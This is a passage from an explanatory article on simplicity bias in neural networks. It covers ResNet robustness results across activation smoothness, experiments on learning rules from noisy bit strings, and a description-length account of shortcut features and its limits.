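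The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on several tests. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer test sets with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The corrupted images have defects such as blur, fog and noise, and the adversarial images come from PGD, a gradient-based attack.

| Test | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
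| CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| Corrupted images | 79.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial images (PGD) | 41.2% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

A stronger bias helped on new images but hurt under this attack. The best level of bias also depended on the dataset. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the best ResNets had β = 0.9, closer to an ordinary ReLU. A vision transformer did best on iWildCam when the researchers increased its complexity slightly.

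Another possible explanation for the adversarial result is that smoother units give the attacker more useful gradients. Consistent with this, ResNet-101 was also slightly less accurate on adversarial images made with the smoother ResNet-50 (β = 0.7) than on those made with the standard ResNet-50 (53.5% versus 55.3%).

The measure also concerns frequencies in the *image*, not in the network function. A linear classifier that responds only to fine texture would count as very complex, although its function has no bends. These results therefore show that tasks differ in how much fine image detail a network should use, which is a separate question from how much its output should oscillate.

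### Learning a clean rule from noisy inputs

Errors in the training inputs can make a simple function fit the training data best even when it isn't the correct rule. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, generated random strings of bits, labelled them with a fixed rule, and then flipped each bit with probability p. They trained transformers and LSTMs on the noisy strings paired with their original labels, and tested whether the networks had learned the rule.

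Suppose the rule outputs 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and p = 0.25. When all three bits are 1 in a noisy string, the probability that they were all 1 in the original is 0.75³, or about 42%, so 0 is the better answer. The best predictor for noisy strings therefore always outputs 0. It is right 87.5% of the time, while applying the true rule to the noisy bits is right 85.5% of the time. But on clean strings the true rule is always right, and always outputting 0 is wrong whenever the answer is 1.

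Noise generally makes the best predictor less sensitive than the rule. For a random rule on many bits, flipping one bit changes the rule's answer half the time. According to Peters and colleagues' formula, the same flip changes the best predictor's answer about 43% of the time when p = 0.1, and 24% when p = 0.3.

Parity is an exception. As long as p is below ½, an even number of flips is more likely than an odd number, so applying parity to the noisy bits is the best way to predict the label. Similarly, when the label is a majority vote among an odd number of bits, the best prediction is the majority of the noisy bits. Transformers learned such rules more reliably than LSTMs did. On votes among three or five bits, with modest noise, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs.

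Across 3,200 random rules that each depended on five to eight bits, transformers typically failed to recover the rule, although their predictions on noisy strings were nearly as good as possible. This alone is weak evidence against simplicity bias, because training rewarded them for predicting noisy data, which the true rule often did less well.

A more careful experiment used a rule that, on noisy strings, was almost as accurate as the best predictor but much more sensitive. Transformers still moved towards the less sensitive function. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, but only when the term's weight was within a narrow range. The bias was therefore part of what had kept them from learning it. The effect requires fairly high noise, which the researchers acknowledge may not occur in natural datasets.

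### When a complex feature pays for itself

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues explain shortcuts as a choice between descriptions of the data. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they already have. You can first send a model that predicts the labels, and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. The total length is

(bits to describe the model) + N × (average bits per label, given the model).

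The best choice is the model with the shortest total. The first term matters most when N is small, and the second when N is large.

Suppose colour predicts a binary label correctly 75% of the time, and the shape of a digit always predicts it. Encoding each label then takes 0.81 bits given the colour and none given the shape. If the shape model takes 2,000 more bits to describe, the colour shortcut gives the shorter total description until there are about 2,500 images (2,000/0.81).

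More data can also lead a network to learn a complex, unreliable feature instead of a reliable one. If 15% of the labels are wrong, each label still takes 0.61 bits to encode once the shape is known. Suppose a complicated mark in the background, combined with colour, reveals every label in the training data, including the wrong ones. If that model takes another 20,000 bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 33,000 images, even though it will fail wherever the marks are different. Limiting the data can therefore keep the network from learning the mark.

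Marty and colleagues tested both switches on coloured digits by training a fully connected network to tell whether each digit was at least 5. Each mark was one of many random patterns in the last column of pixels. They varied how well the features predicted the label and how many patterns the network had to memorise. Across these settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

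This success is less surprising given how description length is measured. Marty and colleagues train a network on progressively more examples of one feature and add up its extra loss on new examples before it has fully learned that feature. A feature therefore counts as simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The theory uses the learning curve for each feature on its own to predict which one a network will use when several are present. The prediction is useful, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

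The theory also assumes that training finds the best description. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) gave networks five easy features that each predicted the label 60% of the time, and one parity feature that always predicted it. Even with unlimited new examples, a transformer failed to learn the parity feature when the parity involved enough bits. A fully connected network did better, though the two networks also differed in size and training settings. So even with enough data to make a complex feature worth learning, a network may not learn it in the available training time.

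### Is simplicity at fault, or the measure?

One response to these cases is that they show a mismatch between a particular measure of simplicity and a task, rather than a failure of simplicity itself. Parity and modular addition are complex when measured by frequency or sensitivity, but short programs can compute them. On this view, a network with sine units succeeds because it has a simplicity bias that suits the task.

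Another of Paren's experiments supports this view. The label was the parity of eight bits in a 16-bit string. After training on 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, both a fully connected network and a transformer classified new strings perfectly. They had learned parity rather than one of the many unstructured functions that fit the same examples. Yet flipping a random bit changes this label half the time, as it does for a typical random function, so low sensitivity can't explain why they learned parity.

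The response works less well for shortcuts. Colour is easier to use than a digit's shape by any ordinary measure, but it is the wrong feature. Marty and colleagues argue that choosing it when data are scarce is "not a failure of the learner", because the data don't yet justify a more complex model. They may be right, but the network still fails when the colour changes.

The claim could also become impossible to test. Description length depends on the language, so after any success we could find a measure by which the learned function was simple. Paren lists several incompatible definitions of simplicity in current use, from the number of straight pieces in a class boundary to the length of the shortest program. For simplicity to explain why a network generalises, researchers have to choose the measure before they see which function the network learns.
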